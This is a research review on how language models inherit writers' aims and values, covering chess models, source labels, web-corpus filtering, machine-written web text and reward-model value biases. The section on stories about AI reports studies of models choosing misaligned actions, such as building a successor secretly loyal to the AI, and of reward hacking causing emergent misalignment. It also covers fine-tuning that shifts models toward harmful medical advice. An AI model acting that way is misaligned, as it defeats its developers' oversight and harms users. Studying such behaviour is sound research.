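Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The text consisted of the moves in standard notation and the result. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. For each model, the researchers kept only games by players up to a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the points.)

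Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels, as a test of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, at which a model almost always selects the most probable next character, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither was stronger than the best players in its training data.

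The endogenous reward ranks the moves in a position by their probability, so playing at a very low temperature is close to always choosing the move with the highest reward. These models therefore pursued the players' shared goal better than the players did, by following a reward inferred from their games. This is strong evidence that such a reward can reflect what people were trying to do, at least when they shared a goal.

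Zhang and colleagues prove that a model which exactly reproduces the average of its expert players can't do better than the best of them. Choosing the most probable move can do better, because it works like a majority vote among the players, in which independent errors cancel. A good move can be the most probable one even if each player usually misses it.

Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. Reducing it from 1 to 0.001 raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the common view that weak players play sensibly until they make one terrible move.

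### Errors and goals that don't cancel

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were not diverse enough. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

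A low temperature would be harmful when many players make the same mistake. If more players made that mistake than found the good move, the model would play the mistake every time, and the recovered reward would rank it first, although nobody wanted to make it.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used simulated writers to test how errors in training text affect a model. They made up facts about fictional people and places, gave each writer a partly false copy, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the paragraphs the writers produced. In one test, each writer had a random 20% of the facts right. A model trained on 100 such writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single writer's.

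Even when most people share a misconception, the truth can be more common in the text if people write mainly about what they know. Suppose 90 people are wrong about a tax rule and ten accountants are right. If each person writes about it once, the wrong version is nine times as common. If each accountant writes about it ten times, the right version appears 100 times and the wrong one 90. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet models reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough writers and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Giving more weight to people who write more helps here, although it distorted the result for the high street.

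Conflicting goals differ from mistakes because the writers share no right answer that a model could recover. *Transcendence* evaluates every expert by the same reward in its proofs. At a low temperature, a model trained on the high street letters would always propose closing the street, and would drop the shopkeepers' answer as if it were a mistake.

A chess experiment could test this directly by mixing ordinary games with games of a variant in which players try to lose all their pieces. If most of the games were of the variant, a low-temperature model would probably open with moves suited to the variant. The two goals would interfere most at the start, because later moves would usually reveal which game was being played. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abreu and colleagues tried such a mixture.

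When players share a goal, training a separate model on each player's games may change little. *CHSM8* (2026) describes 14 copies of a chess model, each fine-tuned on one top player's games. Fine-tuning changed the copies' accuracy in predicting their own player's moves in new games by −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points. Their strength stayed within 40 rating points of the original model's.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports larger benefits from specialisation. Its system combines models that were each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games, and all of them played better against Stockfish than the model they started from. The paper attributes the combined system's advantage to this specialisation rather than to the diversity of its members. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because grandmasters' games may be better examples, with fewer errors to average out.

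### One model at several levels of skill

Another way to handle differences between players is to tell the model about them. Maia-2, a chess model, predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which changing the rating label changes Maia-2's prediction from a blunder to the best move. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move.

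On these positions, Maia-2 predicted the best move 14.4% of the time with rating labels below 1200 and 89.4% of the time with labels between 1800 and 1999. The positions and the model's weights were the same in both cases. With the lowest label, a reward computed from the model's probabilities would rank the blunder above the best move. That ranking would match what weak players do but not what they want, since a player rated 1000 is usually trying to win as much as anyone else.

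The model still had information about better moves when it predicted blunders. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and this barely changed with the rating label. They then retrained only the model's final layer, which holds about 8% of its parameters, to choose the best move. On new positions with labels below 1200, the model's accuracy at choosing that move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

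The retraining used the right moves as examples, so the experiment doesn't establish that the original model had already computed them. But the final layer could learn to select them only if the internal states contained enough information to distinguish good moves from bad ones. A reward inferred from the model's predictions for weak players would omit most of that information.

### Labels that keep sources apart

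Labels can do the same for ordinary text. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the example of a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to infer the source from the text so far, and its predictions mix the two sources just as the pooled reward mixes writers. A few Reddit-style sentences raise the estimated probability that the text comes from Reddit, which changes the predictions for everything that follows. A model that receives the source as a separate input doesn't have to infer it from the text.

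In the high street example, labelling each letter by group would let one model learn both groups' preferences. At a temperature of 1, the reward for closing the street would be 4.2 points higher than for leaving it open with the cyclists' label, and 4.2 points lower with the shopkeepers' label. The pooled reward favours closing it by 0.4 points, which describes neither group. Someone would still have to decide which label to use when the council asks for advice.

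In an early experiment with labels for offensive language, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, as reported in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. For one model, they used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, a method called *conditional training*. When they started this model's output with the "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. The labelled model had still learned from the offensive sentences, but it could distinguish them from the rest.

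According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), later work also reduced toxicity by adding such markers to only a fraction of the training text. But the markers record a classifier's judgement of the words, not the writer's purpose. A villain's insult in a novel would probably get the "bad" marker even if the novelist wanted readers to despise him for it.

Labelling text by its source avoids that judgement. In the main experiment of *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document. They removed the names for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

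Putting a website's name in front of a question then changed the model's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions when the prompt had no name, the name of an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, or the name of a trivia site.

| Name in the prompt | Commonsense questions | Harder science questions | Questions on elementary science facts |
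|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 45.7 | 52.4 |

These differences are moderate, but they come from changing only the label. When the label named Wikipedia, the model was also several times less likely to produce toxic output than a model trained in the ordinary way, without labels. A reward computed from this model's probabilities would therefore depend on the website named in the prompt, much as Li and colleagues' reward depended on whether the system prompt concerned academic work or entertainment.

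It is less clear which labels help. Gao and colleagues found that topic labels generated by a language model could also work. But *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that only web addresses sped up training, while labels for topic and educational quality made no noticeable difference. One possible reason is that a reader can often recognise a text's topic from its first sentences but can't as easily tell where it came from.

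Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring the information they contain when they are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this using artificial languages with hidden properties the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties from short unlabeled prompts, but caught up on longer ones. This matters for inferring writers' aims because the pooled reward is already least reliable at the start of a text.

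Labelling the training text helps a model separate only the groups that the labels name. If a shop's website carries both a paid review of an acne mask and a sincere one, both would get the same source label, so a model trained with source labels would still mix them. Separating them would require a label showing which reviewers were paid, and paid reviewers have good reason to hide that.

### Stories about AI systems

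Changing how text portrays a character can test whether a model learns the character's behaviour or the author's wishes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with text about AI. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. These documents made up about 1% of the text and were written by other language models in the style of research papers, news articles, textbooks and science fiction.

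The researchers asked the models to choose what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with an acceptable option and a misaligned one. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles. The researchers created no matching documents for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks.

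| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect. It was just as large on questions that had no matching documents, so simple memorisation can't explain it. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't extend to those questions, perhaps partly because the ordinary text already contained many accounts of misbehaving machines.

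These results look more like models imitating characters than inferring what writers wanted. Tice and colleagues describe the questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" persona will behave. Many people who write about deceptive AI want to prevent it, and a novelist may write about it only because the story needs a villain. If models had learned the wish behind a warning, we would expect removing such text to make misaligned choices more common, but they became less common.

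However, the removal does not isolate the effect of warnings. The filter targeted discussion of AI in general as well as evil machines, and flagged about 9% of the original training data, so it also removed neutral and favourable discussion. The test also measured only predictions of what an AI would do, and a model might infer that an author disapproves of a deceptive AI while still predicting that an AI would deceive.

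A better test would keep the AI character's behaviour the same and vary the author's attitude towards it. One set of documents could present the character's deceptions as warnings, and another could present the same deceptions as triumphs. If a model only imitates characters, both sets should have about the same effect. The four conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* don't include this comparison, and in the documents about well-behaved AI, the author probably also appeared to approve of the character's choices.

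Adding synthetic documents only near the end of training generally changed the base models more than spreading about ten times as many throughout. The order in which a model reads texts does not affect the pooled reward if training reaches the lowest possible penalty. Real training stops before then, so the recovered reward can depend on the order of the text as well as its content.

Later training could even reverse the effect of training on text about badly behaved AI. After the same instruction tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on that text made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The ordinary model still made them 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.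 Their models, with about a billion parameters, produced more toxic text when the training data contained more of it, but the toxicity was then easier to remove.

Text can also change what a model states without changing the rest of its behaviour. Some models learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. They may then misbehave in unrelated situations, a form of *emergent misalignment*. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on synthetic documents claiming that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this claim, even in debates and under hostile questioning, but the documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Researchers did prevent it by describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompts.

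*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment with a more encouraging result, by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which documents separating reward hacking from bad behaviour eliminated the misalignment. The paper takes this as evidence that models learn personas from their training text. The two findings suggest that the effect depends on details researchers don't yet understand, so a model that repeats a writer's opinion may not have adopted the preferences that go with it.

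### What a thousand examples can change

The experiments so far measured chess games, answers or offensive language, which gave only indirect evidence about the reward. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured something much closer to the reward. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 1,000 questions asking for medical advice and 1,000 asking for financial advice. Each question had a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. In one medical example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a medical professional should see her that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need for an emergency visit.

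The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, each with about eight billion parameters, on one subject at a time. Supervised training applied ordinary next-token prediction to the harmful answers only. Direct preference optimisation used both answers in each pair and treated the harmful one as preferred. The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs that a different language model had written, covering eight subjects including careers, law and home repairs.

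They calculated the average log-probability per token of both answers in each pair and checked which was higher. This average is the log-probability behind the endogenous return, corrected for length. The table shows how often the harmful answer scored higher. The last column gives results for reward models built from the same chat models and fine-tuned on the same pairs.

| Chat model and training subject | Before | Supervised training | Preference optimisation | Reward model after training |
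|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

(For the Llama reward model with financial training, the paper gives 97.6% elsewhere. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

Supervised training on a thousand answers about one subject changed how the model ranked answers on many others. It mostly removed the model's earlier tendency to favour sound advice, so the model's probabilities became a poor guide to which answer was safe. A result near 50% doesn't mean that the model acquired a strong preference for harmful advice.

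The two kinds of reward already disagreed before Puri and Prakash did any training. The Llama chat model scored the harmful answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs, while the Llama reward model, which had learned from a very large set of comparisons, scored the sound answer higher in every pair.

The effect on generated text was smaller and followed a different pattern. On eight open-ended questions, the models with supervised training gave misaligned answers between 1.2% and 8% of the time. The models with preference optimisation gave no misaligned answers out of 800, even though the Llama versions favoured harmful text more often when scoring pairs. A reward computed from probabilities can therefore change considerably without a similar change in what the model writes.

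Nobody involved wanted a child with a seizure to go without care, so the new ranking doesn't express any writer's wish. Puri and Prakash observe that the harmful answers tend to be more reassuring, so a model trained on them may have learned to favour reassurance. For the reward models, they ran a comparison in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. Harmful answers then scored higher in 9.5% of pairs for the Llama reward model, up from zero. The main results for the chat models don't include such a comparison, so some of the change from about 25% to 55% could come from tone.

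### Limits of the evidence

Most of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at working out who wrote a text and why. That would improve their predictions but not necessarily bring the reward closer to the writers' aims. For example, Maia-2 would predict weak players' blunders better if it understood those players better. Most of the experiments also rely on single training runs, because repeating them is expensive, so small differences such as the rise from 45% to 51% in *Alignment Pretraining* should be treated with some caution.

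Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for changing the original corpus. Puri and Prakash trained their models on the 1,000 examples last. The same examples scattered through trillions of tokens would probably have had far less effect, given how much the position of the documents mattered in Tice and colleagues' results. Puri and Prakash's result shows that a small amount of text can change the ranking, but not how much of a web corpus would have to change to get the same effect.

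Researchers have mostly measured behaviour rather than the recovered reward, which is the biggest gap. Measuring both would be fairly easy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two base models' log-probabilities as a relative reward. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could use this method to find out which responses gain or lose reward when stories about well-behaved AI make up 1% of the training text.

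In the experiments where the writers' aims were known, all the writers except the chess players were programs. A more direct test would be to pay people to review products, record what each person thought of the product and what instructions they received, and train models on different mixtures of paid and sincere reviews. Researchers could then check whether the recovered reward followed the writers' opinions, their instructions or the most common wording.

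## Whose text and whose values existing models carry

Outside such experiments, developers train models on whatever text they can collect. The pooled reward weights people by how much of that text they wrote, so the choice of text determines whose habits the reward reflects.

### What a web corpus contains

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies publicly accessible web pages. Datasets built from it have trillions of tokens and usually come without a summary of their contents, as Wettig, Lo and colleagues point out in *Organize the Web* (2025). To find out what one contained, they defined 24 topics and 24 formats and had a large language model label a sample of pages. They then trained small classifiers on those labels and applied them to a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens.

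Personal blogs were the largest format, with 22.9% of the text. Product pages made up 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. User reviews were 1.9%, slightly less than spam and advertising. The pages came from nearly 15 million sites, of which only about 18,500 supplied more than a thousand pages.

It is hard to tell who wrote a text from its format, since the owner, an agency or the manufacturer may have written a shop's product page. *AboutMe* (2024) got more information about writers from website owners' descriptions of themselves, which often mention an occupation or a place. This works only for people who have a website and describe themselves on it.

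### How filters change the mix

Developers discard most of the text they collect. Wettig and colleagues started with about 1.6 trillion tokens. Simple rules against junk and the removal of repeated text cut this to 200 billion. They then tried two widely used *quality filters*, programs that score each page so developers can keep the best. Each filter selected about 30 billion tokens, less than 2% of the original text.

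FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, using a small model trained on a larger language model's ratings. DCLM-fasttext identifies pages that resemble a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of text in several formats.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
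| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

These changes are large enough to reverse a recovered preference, even though what the writers wanted stays the same. Suppose a model has to continue a sentence that appears equally often per word of text in comment sections and in knowledge articles. Before filtering, at a temperature of 1, the reward for continuing it like a comment is 0.8 points higher than the reward for continuing it like an article. It is 1.2 points lower after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 0.6 points higher after filtering with DCLM-fasttext.

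If the prompt makes it clear that the text is a review, the reward depends on which reviews were kept in the training data. A paid review that lists an acne mask's cooling feel and green colour might well look more educational than a sincere one that says only "love it", though this is a guess.

Training on the filtered text raised average benchmark accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext, but it made models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Their average loss per token on unfiltered pages rose by about 0.2 with FineWeb-Edu and 0.15 with DCLM-fasttext. Developers judge filters mainly by benchmarks, so they have good reason to accept a model that predicts most web writers' text less accurately.

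Filters also favour some groups of people over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined a filter of the kind used for GPT-3 and argued that it favours text by a narrow, powerful part of society. As *AboutMe* summarises the evidence, the filter gave higher scores to high school newspapers from schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas. *AboutMe* itself found that a filter's results depend heavily on which texts its designers choose as examples of high quality. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language. In a sample labelled by people, African American Language made up a smaller share of the filtered text than of the unfiltered text.

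The inferred reward also depends on how many copies of a text the developer keeps. If 500 shops post the same description of a mask and the developer keeps one copy, the description loses 6.2 points of reward at a temperature of 1 relative to a text that nobody copied. It is hard to say whether counting one copy or all 500 better reflects what people wanted. The shopkeepers chose to post the description, but perhaps only because it was free.

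Combining datasets can reintroduce duplicates. The report on the open model *Apertus* (2025) lists several English web datasets used in training, all partly overlapping subsets of Common Crawl. Two of them were selected with the same education classifier. A page that appears in both may count twice, raising the reward for its wording by up to 0.7 points even though nobody wrote it again.

### Text that no person wrote

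*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest crawl contained text that a language model had generated or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

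Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues measured two detectors' error rates on texts of known origin and on pages from before 2022, when humans wrote almost everything. They then corrected their estimates for those errors. Their uncertainty range for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found a much lower figure. Its researchers sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and counted the pages that a single detector flagged. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) puts the July 2026 share at around 10%.

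The difference in languages can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more machine-written text in English than elsewhere. Detector errors may explain some of it. If a detector catches half of all machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a true share of 18% will be measured as about 10%. The corrected estimate is probably the better one, but the studies also sampled pages differently and may have treated edited text differently.

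Pew Research Center found signs of machine authorship in more than a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those that do may not be typical.

Machine-written text is unevenly spread across websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The machine-written share was 27.5% in the least connected group, which includes hair salons and dog-walking services, and 11.6% in the most connected, which includes large platforms and institutions. Pew found signs of machine-written text on about one in ten .com pages in 2026 but only about one in a hundred .edu or .gov pages. A corpus that favours university and government sites would therefore contain less of it. A filter that selects text resembling GPT-4 conversations might let in more.

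People usually publish chatbot-written pages for a purpose. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to describe a mask, for example, wants to sell the mask. But the chatbot chose the words, so anyone who inferred a reward from them would attribute the chatbot's preferences to the shopkeeper. Developers partly shaped those preferences through training after next-token prediction.

A chatbot's habits can also affect the inferred rewards more than its share of the text suggests. Suppose people write 76% of the descriptions of a product, split evenly among 50 wordings, and a chatbot writes the other 24%, split evenly among three. Each of the chatbot's wordings then has a probability of 8%, compared with about 1.5% for each human one. At a temperature of 1, the reward for each chatbot wording is 1.7 points higher than for each human one.

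### Freedom and love

Developers train models on different corpora. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by researchers mostly at the University of Oxford, tests whether the resulting models differ in their values. The researchers took ten leading reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons, six starting from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models.

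Researchers gave each reward model 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half were about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the models' scores for two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists have tested. Words of *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Words of *communion*, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

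When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that each family gives high scores to certain words whatever the prompt.

The effect was moderate. The two families' average rankings differed by 0.40 to 0.43 times the typical spread within each family, a measure called Cohen's d. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random ranking from one family is higher than a random ranking from the other about 61% of the time.

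In a search over all the tokens that the two families share, the ten answers that the Gemma-based models scored highest included on average 5 communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families therefore favored relationships over personal achievement, but the preference was stronger in the Gemma-based models.

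A second dictionary gave less clear results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may reflect how the models treat particular words more than what the words stand for.

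### The same split before any human comparisons

To find the source of the difference, the researchers examined the language models that such reward models are built from. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the base models.

This comes very close to measuring the endogenous reward, which ranks one-token answers by their probability. The endogenous rewards of the two base models therefore rank the 82 nouns differently.

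The researchers also turned the difference between two models into a reward. Suppose someone starts with model 1 and trains it with a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the usual theory, the result is a model 2 whose probability for each answer is proportional to model 1's probability times e^(βr), where β sets how strongly the reward acts. Turning this round gives r, up to a constant and a scale:

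r = log π₂(answer | prompt) − log π₁(answer | prompt)

The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was made from the other. Apart from the same constant and scale, it also gives the difference between their endogenous rewards. That difference would be zero for every answer if both models had learned the same writers' preferences at the same temperature.

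In practice, very unlikely tokens dominate this score. If one model gives a stray symbol a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other gives it 10⁻¹², the log-ratio is 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. An answer to which the models give probabilities of 10% and 50% then scores 0.48, while the stray symbol's score falls to a few billionths.

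To check the weighted score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words connected with authority, such as "honor" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

They then compared the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" leaned most strongly towards Llama. "Love" leaned most strongly towards Gemma, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

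All the models in the 21 pairings had been instruction-tuned, so the pairings are weaker evidence about pretraining than they first appear. The only evidence from base models is the single pair and the 82 nouns. Scoring one token at a time also misses some words. Llama's highest-scoring tokens include "Friend" and "Har", which may be the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", both words about relationships.

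### How much human comparisons change

The ten reward models came from several developers with different data and methods, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the small Llama and Gemma chat models and used identical settings and comparisons for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection.

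With the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first third and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families", but the gap did not close.

More data helped mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, though the researchers estimate that this takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. It did not work for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others remained after 106,000 comparisons.

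The gap was also striking in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved that model's values too. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the method from that of the data.

These reward models are influenced both by the people who made the comparisons and by the people who wrote the text the starting model was trained on. Using human comparisons instead of an endogenous reward therefore does not fully remove the writers' influence.

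### Asking models for their opinions

Words such as "freedom" are an indirect guide to what people want. Many researchers instead give models questions from opinion polls and compare the answers with those of real populations. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that two OpenAI models with mostly liberal answers gave notably conservative ones on religion, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

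Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges. On 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters, every model they placed was on the Democratic side. The same models appeared fairly moderate compared with Supreme Court justices.

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared the base model with the version tuned for chat in three model families. They placed both on a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3 in the 2022 survey and −2.5 in the 2024 survey. The base models mostly came out near the political centre. The chat versions were 3.0 to 3.4 points further left for Qwen, 2.4 to 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 to 1.6 for Llama. They conclude that the partisan lean comes mainly from tuning and not from the original text.

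This is compatible with the Oxford results, because tuning can move every model family in the same direction on party politics while leaving an older difference between families on other values.

But a place near the centre is weak evidence about what a base model learned from its writers. A model that answered at random would also end up there. So would a model that always answered "support", if the questions included both liberal and conservative policies. Aldahoul and colleagues reversed the order of the options and found that the three base models mostly kept their answers. This is evidence against random answering, but the test would not detect a habit of always answering "support". They dropped a fourth base model because it always chose the option listed first.

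*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave three base models survey questions with numbered options, and each model chose option 1 at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers judged that these answers could not count as value preferences and excluded them. An endogenous reward computed from the same probabilities would nearly always be highest for "1", which at most reflects how people tend to continue a numbered list.

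*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) measured the distance between the probabilities a model gave to survey answers and the proportions of people who chose them, with zero for a perfect match. The distance was 0.173 for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 0.308 for the chat version, which put most of its probability on a single answer.

The smaller distance does not show that the base model had more information about public opinion. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a yes-or-no question. A model with no information about their views that gives each answer 50% is off by 10 points, while a model that correctly gives yes the higher probability, but puts it at 95%, is off by 35.

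A similar problem affects comparisons between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) asked models to answer for people in many countries. It found that the answers for all of them were close together, near the middle of nearly every scale, and markedly different from the real survey results. Such answers could reflect a pooled average of the world's writers or a tendency to choose the middle.

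### When the format changes the answer

Khan and colleagues tested whether such surveys measure anything stable in a model. They gave five chat models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation. One change reversed the order of the options, which ran from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Another had the models reply with a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

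They also asked models to choose between two job application letters written to express opposite cultural values. The models' preferences shifted when the prompt described the reader as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, or when the models had to give reasons before the rating.

Mazeika and others had claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues, in their clearest example, gave the model pairs of countries and four possible answers, each favouring one country over the other, and it did rank some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

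Both results can come from the same probabilities. Suppose a model gives 98% to "no preference", 1.2% to one country and 0.8% to the other. If the researcher removes "no preference" and the other scores stay the same, the two countries get 60% and 40%. The model then appears to have a clear preference, based on 2% of its original probability.

Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country did not help much. On average, their answers were 6.1 times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Using a program to optimise the prompts reduced this ratio to 1.9, which means that a country's answers were still closer to another country's than to the models'.

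Aldahoul and colleagues found more stable answers. Among the 33 models that took a stance on at least half the questions under every wording, most answers stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or stopped asking the model to answer as a voter. Questions about familiar policies with two possible answers may be easier to answer consistently than questions about values on a scale. Including the ten models left out of this check would probably have made the answers look less stable.

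Khan and colleagues tested only chat models, and they say their results do not make such surveys fundamentally invalid. But we should expect unstable answers from the endogenous reward, because nothing in next-token training makes it consistent across two versions of a question that people would treat as the same.

### Tracing a difference to its writers

The objection about format is weaker against the split between Llama and Gemma than against most survey results, because the split held across 54 wordings and reversed when the question was reversed. So at least one of these models does not accurately reflect what people in general prefer, and probably neither does, since neither company set out to collect a representative sample of humanity.

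It is much harder to say whose preferences Llama and Gemma do reflect, because Meta and Google have not published the training corpora. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of such data in general as "complex, layered, and opaque". Llama's corpus might contain more political writing or fewer family blogs than Gemma's, or the two companies might have filtered similar pages differently. The architecture and the length of training could also matter.

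Other language models may have written some of the text that existing models were trained on. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that we can't rule this out for recent base models such as Llama. A preference for "Freedom" could then have come partly from an older chatbot, which got it from a corpus and a group of annotators that outsiders can't examine either.

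Publishing the corpora would help a lot. Researchers could find the passages where someone names the greatest thing in the world, count the answers, check which sites they came from, and retrain a small model without those passages. They would still have to work out why each person gave that answer, since "freedom" might come from a refugee describing her life or from a copywriter selling motorcycles.
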